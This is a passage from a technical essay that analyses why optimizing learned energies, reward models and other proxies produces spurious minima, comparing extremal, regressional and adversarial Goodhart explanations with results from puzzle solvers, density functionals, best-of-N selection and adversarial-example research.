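Searches for stable crystals have the same form. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. If no training structure has two atoms very close together, the network has no data on how strongly atoms repel each other at that distance, and minimizing the predicted energy may push them into one another. A quantum-mechanical calculation on the resulting structure reveals the error. Developers often add the bad structure to the training data with its correct energy, retrain the network and search again.

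In offline design, the developer has a fixed set of measured designs, such as proteins with known activity. A network learns to predict the measurements, and gradient ascent then changes a design to raise its predicted score, in effect minimizing an energy. The ascent can improve a design at first and later damage it, while the predicted score keeps rising. Checking a new design takes another experiment, so the developer can't correct the network after each search. Instead, the developer can run the ascent during training and lower the predicted scores of the designs it finds, without measuring them. This treats those designs as negative samples and may reject some good ones.

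### Puzzle solvers that keep improving

The answer to a puzzle is easy to check, so we can tell when more minimization helps. Chen and colleagues trained their Sudoku solver with four rounds of refinement and then tested it with up to 64.

| Rounds | Solved in one attempt | Solved by the lowest-energy result of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
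| 64 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Each round at test time has 21 descent steps, so 64 rounds take 1,344 steps. The training settings allowed at most 78 steps per run.

Most runs did not need so many rounds. When Chen and colleagues stopped each run once its gradient was small, the average fell to 5.6 rounds and accuracy stayed at 99.4%, so the extra rounds mainly help a few slow runs. They do no visible harm to the others, which stay at the right answer for more than a thousand further steps, even with noise. We would expect this if the right answer were at the bottom of a deep, wide dip.

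About 0.1% of the puzzles remain unsolved after five attempts, although five failures in a row would practically never happen if each attempt failed independently 0.6% of the time. After eight attempts, roughly 340 puzzles in the test set are still unsolved. These puzzles may have a false minimum or just a local trap that is very hard to avoid.

Starting descent at the right answer could help tell which. Many internal states can decode to the same grid, which complicates this. But Chen and colleagues already construct states that decode exactly to a given solution for other puzzles, so a similar construction should be possible for Sudoku.

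Without the loss term that rewards settling only on right answers, the score drops to 45.3%, but replacing that term with a separate learned signal for when to stop, as in older solvers, gives 92.4%. Much of the term's benefit may therefore come from providing some way to decide when to stop, rather than from removing false minima.

### Training for a longer search

Other systems also run for many more steps than they used in training. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced IREM, which trains with five unrolled descent steps. On shortest-path problems, IREM trained on graphs with at most 10 nodes, and running more steps still improved its results on graphs with up to 30.

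Du and colleagues warned that a longer search could make the answers worse, because five steps may end far from the minimum. They therefore use a replay buffer like Du and Mordatch's, which starts some searches from earlier results. This helps with an energy such as E = −(x·sin x)·y, which gives the right answer after ten steps and then overshoots. If training restarts from the ten-step answer, the next steps move away from it and the loss is no longer zero. The buffer thus penalizes an energy on which the search does not come to rest. In IREM's shortest-path test, the buffer reduced the error from 0.0491 to 0.0287.

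The Energy-Based Transformers of Gladstone and colleagues use two or three minimization steps during training. The results below are for predicting nested brackets, which are unlike the ordinary text in the models' training data. Each figure is a reduction in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Training variant | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and choosing the lowest energy |
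|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Same step size every time | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| Same number of steps every time | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |

Random step sizes and step counts matter most. Without either, a longer search on its own does not help. The replay buffer matters less here than in IREM, and without it more steps bring a larger gain. But these are percentage gains, so a variant can have a larger one because it starts from a worse prediction.

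Selection by energy was less reliable early in training. When Gladstone and colleagues had trained a model on relatively little text, choosing the lowest-energy prediction out of 10 was sometimes worse than choosing it out of 2. They thought the likely cause was a false minimum, a bad prediction with very low energy. The problem shrank with more training, which is one reason they claim that combining the verifier and generator in one model avoids the exploitation of false minima.

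### Learning the slope from noisy answers

Some solvers never follow their own search during training. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, add noise to right answers and teach the energy's slope to remove it. For a right answer y and noise ξ, the noisy answer is

ỹ = √(1 − σ²)·y + σξ

and training makes the gradient at ỹ close to ξ. Their method, IRED, uses ten noise levels σ, each with its own energy. The search starts from pure noise on the smoothest energy and moves to sharper ones, rejecting any step that raises the energy.

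To make the right answer's energy the lowest, IRED adds a contrastive loss based on that energy, E⁺, and the energy E⁻ of a corrupted answer:

loss = ln(1 + exp(E⁺ − E⁻))

The loss is 0.69 if the correct and corrupted answers have equal energy and 0.05 if the corrupted answer's energy is higher by 3. Du and colleagues trained IRED on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in and also tested it on harder puzzles with 17 to 34.

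| Method | Accuracy on usual puzzles | Accuracy on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy steps, as in a diffusion model | 97.0% | 35.0% |
| One descent step on each energy | 98.8% | 45.1% |
| Several descent steps on each energy | 99.3% | 59.7% |
| Several steps, trained with the contrastive loss | 99.4% | 62.1% |

More minimization gained almost 15 percentage points on the harder puzzles, and the contrastive loss gained 2.4.

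The contrastive loss can matter far more. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* applies a similar method to puzzles larger than those in its training data by adding up the energies of their parts. For the eight-queens puzzle, it learns the energy of a single row and applies it to every row, column and diagonal. Training without the contrastive loss gave a valid board in 6 of 100 attempts, training with the contrastive loss alone gave none, and training with both losses gave 97.

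That success also required a strong search. The method runs many candidates in parallel, and at each stage copies those with low energy and drops those with high energy. With 8 candidates it found 9 valid boards in 100 attempts, with 128 it found 87, and with 1,024 it found 97. The failures seem to come mostly from local traps, though rare false minima could still lower the success rate with even more candidates.

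### False minima in the successful group

The successful solvers have false minima too. When IRED fails at Sudoku, it sometimes gives an invalid board lower energy than the correct one. We don't know how many of its failures on the harder puzzles happen this way, but those puzzles have fewer clues than most training puzzles. Training coverage depends on both the problem and the candidate answer, so a search that is safe on familiar puzzles may fail after the same number of steps on an unfamiliar one.

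Chen and colleagues found a clearer case in shortest-path mazes. Their energy sums one term per cell, and an early version learned negative terms for the cells on a path. A longer path could therefore have lower energy than the shortest one. If each path cell contributed −0.1, for example, 20 extra cells would lower the energy by 2. The same energy function caused less trouble in Sudoku because the number of cells to fill is fixed.

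They fixed this by forcing every cell's term to be positive or zero. The network then learned higher terms for path cells than for open ones, which discourages detours. This changed the form of the energy and required no new negative samples, although detours would also have been useful negatives.

The maze results also show that the test must accept every correct answer. The solver gets 87.4% of the mazes right in one attempt under the standard test, which accepts only one shortest path even if there are several. If any shortest path counts, it gets 94.1%. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from five attempts adds only 0.7 points to the 94.1%, far less than extra attempts add in the eight-queens puzzle.

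### What separates the two groups

A bounded search space, like the sphere in Chen and colleagues' solver, is not enough. Costa and colleagues restricted their search to non-negative densities that add up to one particle, and the standard networks still failed. Snyder and colleagues were helped by a much tighter restriction, which left only five of 500 directions.

Discrete answers help partly because they hide small errors. A Sudoku cell is right as long as the correct digit gets the highest score, even if the scores are somewhat off. A density has no such tolerance, so every deviation counts as an error. But success doesn't require discrete answers, since IREM also improves with more steps on tasks with continuous answers, such as adding large matrices and filling in their missing entries.

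The effect of randomized training varies widely between systems. Fixing the step size instead of randomizing it eliminated nearly all the gains in the Energy-Based Transformers, but in Chen and colleagues' solver it reduced accuracy only from 99.0% to 97.6%. The effect of contrastive terms varies just as much, as the Sudoku and eight-queens results show.

The most consistent difference is whether training teaches the energy's slope at the points where the search will go.

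| System | Where training constrains the slope | Longer minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Density functionals, standard networks | Only indirectly, through energies at exact densities | Soon unstable |
| Density functionals, averaging networks | Same as above | Stable |
| Chen and colleagues' solver, IREM, Energy-Based Transformers | On the network's own descent paths | Usually helps |
| IRED and the compositional energies | At right answers with many amounts of noise | Helps |

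We think this explains most of the contrast. A search that starts from noise passes through states somewhat like noisy answers, so IRED can train on similar states without running the search during training. The density functionals learned only from finished answers, and their first step already went in directions without data. This is what the extremal explanation predicts. The averaging networks are the exception, showing that a suitable architecture can sometimes substitute for better coverage.

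The comparison is still between different problems, networks and laboratories. The puzzle solvers were all built for search, while the first density functionals were built to predict energies. A proper experiment would train the same density functional with and without its own descent paths.

### Does retraining cure the failure or move it?

Adding a false minimum to the training data raises its learned energy, but the next search may find another. For example, let y measure movement in a direction in which the training data never vary, so every example has y = 0. Let the true energy be y²/2 and the network's initial energy be −y. Four descent steps with η = 0.5 take the search from y = 0 to y = 2, where the learned energy is −2 and the true energy is 2.

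We now add this point to the training data with its true energy, retrain, and search again from y = 0. We do this with two models, one that can represent only straight lines and one that can also learn a curve. Both keep an energy of 0 at y = 0, and each retraining changes the parameters as little as possible.

| Points added | Straight-line energy | Where its search ends | Curved energy | Where its search ends |
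|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −y | 2 | −y | 2 |
| 1 | y | −2 | −0.6y + 0.8y² | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5y² | 0 |

In the straight-line model, the first correction moves the failure to the opposite side. The second flattens the energy completely, so the search stays at the right answer but the energy no longer distinguishes it from wrong ones. The curved model's minimum moves most of the way to the right answer after one correction, and the model learns the true energy after two.

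Real problems have many more directions. In Snyder and colleagues' problem, a general quadratic energy over the 491 uncovered directions has 491 slopes and about 121,000 curvatures to learn. Each new point gives us one number if we train only on its energy, but 500 if we also train on its slope. This is a good reason to train on slopes when we can compute them.

The published results mostly show partial fixes. Training IREM on its search's own results, through a replay buffer, removed about 40% of the error. The compositional method gives a larger gain on 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Energies trained on single conditions and then added together solved 57 of 100 problems, and 91 after the sum was trained further on complete solutions. The further training used right answers with added noise, not the wrong answers the search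 had found. Neither result shows whether the remaining failures are old false minima, new ones or local traps.

Density functionals would allow a cheap and decisive test. For a single particle, the exact kinetic energy has a known formula:

T[n] = ∫ n′(x)² / (8 n(x)) dx

where n′ is the slope of the density. The formula also gives the correct energy of the unphysical densities that descent finds, provided they stay positive. One could therefore run unrestricted descent on a learned functional, add the false minima with their correct energies, retrain, and repeat this for many rounds.

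After each round, the experimenters would record how far the new false minimum lies below the right answer. If this gap shrinks towards zero, retraining is fixing the problem, but if it stays the same while minima appear in new places, retraining is only moving the failure. They should also track the error on ordinary ground-state densities. If that error rises, the model is running out of capacity and losing accuracy on right answers to fit the wrong ones.

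## The regressional explanation: selecting for noise in the energy

The regressional explanation attributes spurious minima to noise in the learned energy. This noise can arise because human ratings vary from rater to rater or because a small training set is unrepresentative by chance. If the energy is a candidate's true objective value plus an error, the candidate with the lowest energy tends to have both a low objective value and a negative error. Noise cannot explain the failures of the learned density functionals, because their training energies were practically exact, but few learned energies come from such clean data.

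"Noise" here means only that nothing about a candidate predicts the error in its energy. The energy doesn't have to be random, and a trained network gives the same candidate the same energy every time. The explanation applies even if training missed no region.

### The expected goal at a given score

Let U = −E be the score, V the goal and X the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate with score u and goal value v must have an error of u − v, so the probability density of v is proportional to

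exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/2) = exp(−u²/4) · exp(−(v − u/2)²)

The first factor on the right does not contain v. The second is a normal curve centered on u/2 with variance ½. A candidate with a score of 4 therefore has an expected goal value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise.

Gao and colleagues give the formula for any means and variances:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

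It is exact for independent normal variables and approximately right if V is normal and the error stays within narrow bounds. If the error has nine times the variance of the goal, only a tenth of any extra score reflects the goal.

Even then, more selection never lowers the expected goal, as in Garrabrant's disc example without the boundary. This also holds for any other independent noise with a log-concave density, such as uniform or exponential noise.

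Noise of this kind makes answers disappointing, but it can't make them improve and then get worse, which is what Gao and colleagues saw in their reward models' choices. They concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved, and they expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible.

The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy measures the goal no worse at high scores than at other scores. In the example above, an extra point of score corresponds to half a point of the goal at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental variant, since no inexact measure can avoid it.

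The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but the example shows how experimenters could misread a weak correlation. The correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 among all candidates to 0.30 among the top 1% only because the top scores are so close together. A weak correlation between energy and correctness among the lowest-energy answers is therefore not evidence that the energy has stopped working there.

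### Heavy-tailed errors

The contrast with the extremal explanation weakens if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose half of all candidates are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = −1). Let the error be at least 1 for every candidate and exceed any larger value x with probability 1/x², whether the candidate is right or wrong. We keep only candidates whose score, V plus the error, is above a threshold t. A right candidate passes if its error exceeds t − 1, and a wrong one passes if its error exceeds t + 1.

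| Threshold t | Share of candidates that pass | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 1.8 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 in 22 | 69% |
| 11 | 1 in 118 | 59% |
| 101 | 1 in 10,200 | 51% |

As selection gets stricter, the share of right answers rises at first and then falls almost back to where it started, even though all the candidates come from the same distribution and the error is independent of correctness. With normal errors of standard deviation 2, the share would keep rising, to 94% among the top 1 in 83 candidates and 99% among the top 1 in 63,000. Exponential errors with mean 1 are the borderline case, and the share stays at 88% for every threshold above 1.

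Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result. As t grows, the expected goal E[V | X + V ≥ t] returns to the plain average E[V] under four conditions:

1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite mean.
3. X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, a very large sum almost always comes from one very large draw.
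4. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

The fourth condition matters because selecting for a high score can still find good candidates when the goal is heavy-tailed. If exceptional candidates are much more common than exceptionally large errors, a very high score usually belongs to an exceptional candidate.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the error X is independent of the goal V, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected value of V grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

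Even in the "catastrophic" case, the expected value of the goal V falls only to its average over all candidates. It can't fall further if the error is independent of V, because at any given error x, the candidates that pass are those with V ≥ t − x, and their average V is at least as high as that of all candidates. So if strong selection gives answers that are worse on average than random draws, the error must depend on V.

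El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, where the discrepancy is between the measure and the goal, determines which form occurs.

### How the proof works

Let f be the probability density of V. The expected goal among the candidates that pass is

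E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a cutoff h that grows with t, but slowly.

| Range of V | Its effect on the expected goal when t is large |
|---|---|
| Below −h | Negligible, because such values are rare and would need an error above t + h |
| From −h to h | These candidates all pass about equally often, so their average stays close to E[V] |
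| From h to t − h | Negligible, because two fairly large values are much rarer than one huge error |
| Above t − h | Negligible, because V's tail is too light |

The second row matters most to the argument. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², a candidate with V = 1 is only 1.04 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100 as one with V = −1, because it needs an error above 99 rather than above 101. With standard normal errors, it would be about 10^87 times as likely.

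The third row uses the subexponential condition and the fourth uses p > 1. A value of V near t adds about t times its probability to the average, so that probability must be smaller than the probability of an error near t by more than a factor of t.

### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Light-tailed errors can also do damage if they depend on the goal, even if they average zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 for candidates with V between −1 and 1. All other candidates have no error. To score above 6, an excellent candidate needs V above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. Mediocre candidates get there by luck about once in 800 draws. The expected goal therefore stays bounded, however strong the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. By our calculation it is 1, because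 candidates with V near 1 need the least luck.)

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this kind of reasoning to questions with checkable answers. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. The highest of n normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

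μ + σ√(2 ln n)

For small n the group with the higher mean has the advantage, and for large n the group with the larger standard deviation does. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. In the opposite case it falls and then rises. If one group has both the higher mean and the larger standard deviation, accuracy only rises or only falls.

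Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. We calculated n* for four cases from the means and variances that Yano and colleagues report. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems and MATH a set of competition problems.

| Reward model and problems | Mean score, right / wrong | Standard deviation, right / wrong | n* |
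|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.70 / 1.18 | About 20 |
| Skywork 1.7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.38 / 2.30 | About 280 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama), GSM8K | 11 / 5.7 | 4.7 / 5.3 | About 10^17 |
| Skywork 4B, MATH | 17 / 11 | 5.9 / 4.7 | None |

These values are crude, since the formula is meant for one problem at a time and real scores are not exactly normal. But they show that the catch-up point depends strongly on the spread of the scores. In the third row, right answers have only a slightly smaller standard deviation than wrong ones, and the catch-up point is too far away to matter.

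Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of pairs, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger variance, so accuracy should eventually fall as the number of candidates grows. Most of these falls must occur beyond the range of the experiment, because average accuracy with the 1.7B Skywork model rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192 and was still rising. On the problems where accuracy did fall, it went from 15.8% to 3.7%.

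This rise and fall occurs under pure selection, with roughly normal scores. It doesn't explain why the scores of wrong answers vary more. Wrong answers may just be more diverse, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. They may also be less like the reward model's training data, in which case the larger spread is a coverage problem and the extremal explanation applies.

### Are the errors of real energies heavy-tailed?

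The evidence is thin. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two language reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normally distributed, as were a smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A guided search for high-scoring text found a reward of only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3.

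Kwa and colleagues measured total scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. However, a sample of 16,000 responses is too small to reveal errors that occur once in a million. Light-tailed independent errors would not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on the goal.

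The evidence from chemistry is different. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020) examines a model that predicts the energies of small molecules. The model's errors were strongly non-normal, with very large ones more common than the average error would suggest. Adding the molecules with large errors to the training set improved the error distribution considerably, so some of the heavy tail was error that better training data could remove, not irreducible noise.

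### Six examples and a worse prompt

A recent experiment with language-model prompts is difficult to classify. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, searched for the instruction that best explains six examples of a task, each with an input x and the desired output y. Their energy is

E(prompt) = −ln P(prompt) − Σ ln P(y | prompt, x)

where a language model supplies the probabilities and the sum runs over the six examples. The first term favors fluent prompts, and the second favors prompts that make the desired outputs likely. The search started from a prompt that an older method had written, replaced one token at a time for 1,000 rounds, and kept the prompt with the lowest energy.

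| Task | Energy before → after | Test accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Give a word's second letter | 178 → 91 | 10% → 63% |
| Decide if two sentences use a word in the same sense | 236 → 129 | 8% → 34% |
| Pick the animals from a list | 324 → 147 | 81% → 49% |
| Pick the words that start with a given letter | 191 → 141 | 33% → 14% |

Over 24 tasks, average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%. Accuracy improved on 13 tasks and got worse on nine. In the animal task, the original prompt asked for words that were or could be animals. The new one added "4-5 characters", a length limit unrelated to the task. Zhou and Ou think the limit fit the six examples by accident, and they call this overfitting. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

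Simple arithmetic supports the regressional reading. An irrelevant pattern that holds for half of all inputs has a one in 64 chance of holding for six random examples, so a search that tries 1,000 such patterns would find about 16 that fit all six. Zhou and Ou's search was large enough for this, with about 160,000 attempted replacements across eight parallel runs of 1,000 rounds and 20 tokens each. With 60 examples, such a pattern would practically never fit them all.

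The extremal explanation is that the search moved outside the range of ordinary instructions. The new prompt is garbled, and the language model's probabilities may be less reliable for text so unlike its training data. But garbled wording did not always reduce accuracy. When the task was to name the larger of two animals, the search produced a prompt about finding the "more significant" of two numbers, and accuracy rose from 51% to 66%.

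We therefore think noise in the six examples better explains the animal task, although the published results don't settle it. The fall in energy could also come partly from the fluency term, which isn't directly connected to accuracy.

Testing both prompts on six new examples would help determine why the new prompt had lower energy. If it has higher energy than the old one on the new examples, its earlier advantage was due to chance in the sample. If it still has lower energy but also lower accuracy, the problem is in the energy function itself, and more examples would not fix it.

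The drop to 49% is consistent with the rule that selecting for independent noise can do no worse than a random draw. The search started from a prompt that was already good, and a random 20-token prompt would probably do far worse than 49%.

### A difference in kind or in degree?

Suppose that errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 99.9% of candidates that training covered and 10 for the 0.1% it didn't. Errors above 5 are then about 1,000 times as common as they would be without the second group, and 99.9% of them come from it. If we see only the errors, we will conclude that the energy has heavy-tailed noise, but we will call the same failure extremal if we also know which candidates training covered.

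The regressional and extremal explanations are therefore two ends of a range, from errors that have the same distribution everywhere to errors that are negligible in the covered region and large outside it. A real energy can be anywhere in between, and the molecular energies above probably are.

Errors that location predicts still differ in kind from errors that nothing predicts. We can avoid a bad region or train on it, but when nothing predicts the errors, we can only reduce the noise or select less strongly. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining a reward model on new human ratings as optimization proceeds reduces the loss they attribute to extremal effects but leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

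Systematic errors are evidence against pure noise. In the image experiments, long sampling runs on energies from several research groups all ended in unrealistic images with lower energy. If the errors were independent from image to image, realistic images would have been just as likely as unrealistic ones to have an error that lowered their energy.

### Tests that would separate them

One test is to measure the errors of many candidates in the covered region, use them to calculate how best-of-N should behave, and then run the selection. If noise is the only cause, the result will match the calculation. If quality falls much sooner than calculated, the errors of the selected candidates must be larger than those of ordinary ones. The sample has to be large, because testing the best of 10,000 requires information about errors that occur once in 10,000 candidates.

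Another test is to average several energies. Averaging M networks with independent errors divides the error variance by M. In the first example, averaging four networks would raise the expected goal at a score of 4 from 2 to 3.2. Averaging works less well when the errors have heavy tails, because one huge error can dominate the average. If each error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the probability of an error above 10 is 1% for a single network, about 0.45% for the average of three, and about 0.03% for the median of three.

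Where training does not determine the energy, the energy depends partly on the network's random starting parameters, so averaging networks reduces extremal errors too. An improvement from averaging therefore does not by itself favor the regressional explanation. The experiment should use two sets of networks, one with the same training data but different starting parameters, and the other with different training data but the same starting parameters. Averaging the first set cannot remove noise in the data, so if averaging helps only in the second set, the main cause is noise in the data.

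The easiest test is to train a second energy on separate data, select candidates with the first energy, and score them with the second. If the two errors are independent and both energies have the variances from the first example, candidates that score 4 on the first energy should average 2 on the second, which is also their expected goal value.

This test doesn't require any right answers. We can estimate the size of the noise from how much the two energies differ on ordinary candidates, and check whether the selected candidates' scores drop by the predicted amount. A much larger drop would mean that the first energy's errors are unusually large where the search ends, either because they have heavy tails or because training did not cover that region. The test can miss errors that the two energies share. If both training sets lack the same kind of bad answer, both energies may give it a high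 score, and only a check against the goal itself would catch the mistake.

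## The adversarial explanation and errors close to the data

Separately trained networks often share errors. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Many of them fool even classifiers that the attacker never used. Adversarial examples also matter for the extremal explanation, because an optimizer finds them close to ordinary data, where we would expect training to have determined the network's behavior.

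### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In Garrabrant's taxonomy, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with aims of its own. Machine learning has no such requirement. By the definition in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an adversarial example is an input within a small distance ε of a real one that changes the classifier's answer, although a person would still classify it correctly. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent:

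x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x, label)))

L is the classifier's loss, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.

Energy descent is nearly the same computation as an adversarial attack, since both follow a fixed network's gradient to change an input. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as "cat". The attacker changes the image to lower −ln p(cat | image), which is an energy with "cat" as the problem and the image as the candidate answer. The resulting image still shows a dog but has a very low energy for "cat".

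An adversarial attack starts at a real image and stays near it, while inference usually starts from noise and can go anywhere. The gradient does not depend on whether the person following it wants an error, as an attacker does, or a right answer, as the user of an energy does. Energy descent can therefore find adversarial examples without an adversary in Garrabrant's sense.

### An agent that filters the candidates

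Manheim and Garrabrant give a formal case with a real adversary. A regulator wants G_R but can only select by a metric M_R. An agent wants G_A. It sees the regulator's metric, chooses its own metric M_A, and filters the candidates first:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Suppose X, the error in the regulator's metric M_R, and G_A are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, G_R is standard normal, and all three are independent. The agent removes every candidate with G_A · X = −1, so G_A equals X in those that remain. Half of these still have G_A = 1, so the agent gains nothing until the regulator selects. If the regulator keeps the half with M_R above 0, 84% of them have X = 1 and therefore G_A = 1. With a threshold of 2, 99% do.

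The regulator's own average is the same as it would be without the agent, so checking G_R would not reveal the interference. The regulator is worse off if the two aims conflict. It is also worse off if X is normally distributed, because the agent's filter then selects for large errors in both directions and makes M_R noisier.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal categories refer to statistics. It suggests dividing the category further, for example into cases where an objective's highest point is in the wrong place and cases where the highest point is right but the slopes lead elsewhere. These resemble false minima and local traps, which can occur without an agent. Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned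 goals or poor coordination.

On that view, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who caused it without explaining what was wrong with the energy. The agent in the formal case still needs the error X, so an adversarial explanation and a regressional or extremal one can both be true.

### Errors among the data themselves

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification problem in which the location of the data is known exactly. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point lies on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points.

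They then ran gradient ascent on the loss, returning the point to its own sphere after every step, so every point on the path was a possible data point with the same correct answer. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Geometry makes errors close to the data hard to avoid. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√500, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of one in 10 million, this bound is 0.23.

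A simpler network of theirs shows how errors can be so rare and so close to the data. After a rotation of the axes, it computes Σ α_i z_i² from the coordinates z_i and classifies a point as on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on a million points, 325 coefficients fell outside that range, but it made no errors on 20 million new points.

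Suppose that 499 coefficients are 0.8 and one is 2. At a typical point on the inner sphere no coordinate is large, so the sum is about 0.8 and the answer is right. The sum exceeds 1 only where the coordinate with coefficient 2 is above 0.41 or below −0.41. Fewer than one random point in 10^20 meets this condition, so best-of-N selection would never find the error in practice. But a typical point has to move only 0.42 to reach the error, and the gradient points toward it, so descent would find it almost at once.

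These errors lie on the same sphere as the data, so distance from the data cannot explain them. A lack of constraint partly explains them, because the classification of almost every training point depends on the average of the coefficients and hardly at all on any single one. With an unlimited supply of fresh points, training brought all 500 coefficients into the right range. However, when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect set of coefficients, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The training objective caused these errors, because reducing the average loss made the network worse on rare points.

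Later work showed that the errors are avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the same spheres that makes almost no errors even under attack, using a modest amount of data. It relies on the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and all other pairs are farther apart. The geometry of the spheres also doesn't fully explain errors on real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of only 1.3.

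### Fragile patterns that predict well

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that many attacks exploit patterns that really predict the right answer. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives every allowed small change to the image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making a change too small for people to notice.

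To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It still scored 43.7% when they had changed all images of each class to the same other class, so that the visible content consistently matched a wrong label. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

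This is a problem for the second premise of the extremal explanation, that training did not fix the relation between energy and goal where the search ends up. Training correctly linked these patterns to the label, and more photographs would only strengthen the link.

The best reply is that training covered a cat's fragile pattern, but not in combination with a dog's shape. The energy −(a + 3b) had the same defect, since b was a perfect guide as long as it moved together with a. Stevinson and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

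If that is right, training on such combinations should help, and it partly does. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their true labels, to the training data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 83.2% under a weak attack, which changed pixels by at most 3/255 of the full range. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. Changes of up to 16/255 still reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 14.2%.

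Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment, with similar results, and then asked how many attacks exploit predictive patterns. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to four others, trained in the same way from different starting parameters. They counted an attack as a bug of the first network if the other four barely responded. The table uses their loosest cutoff, a response below a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes.

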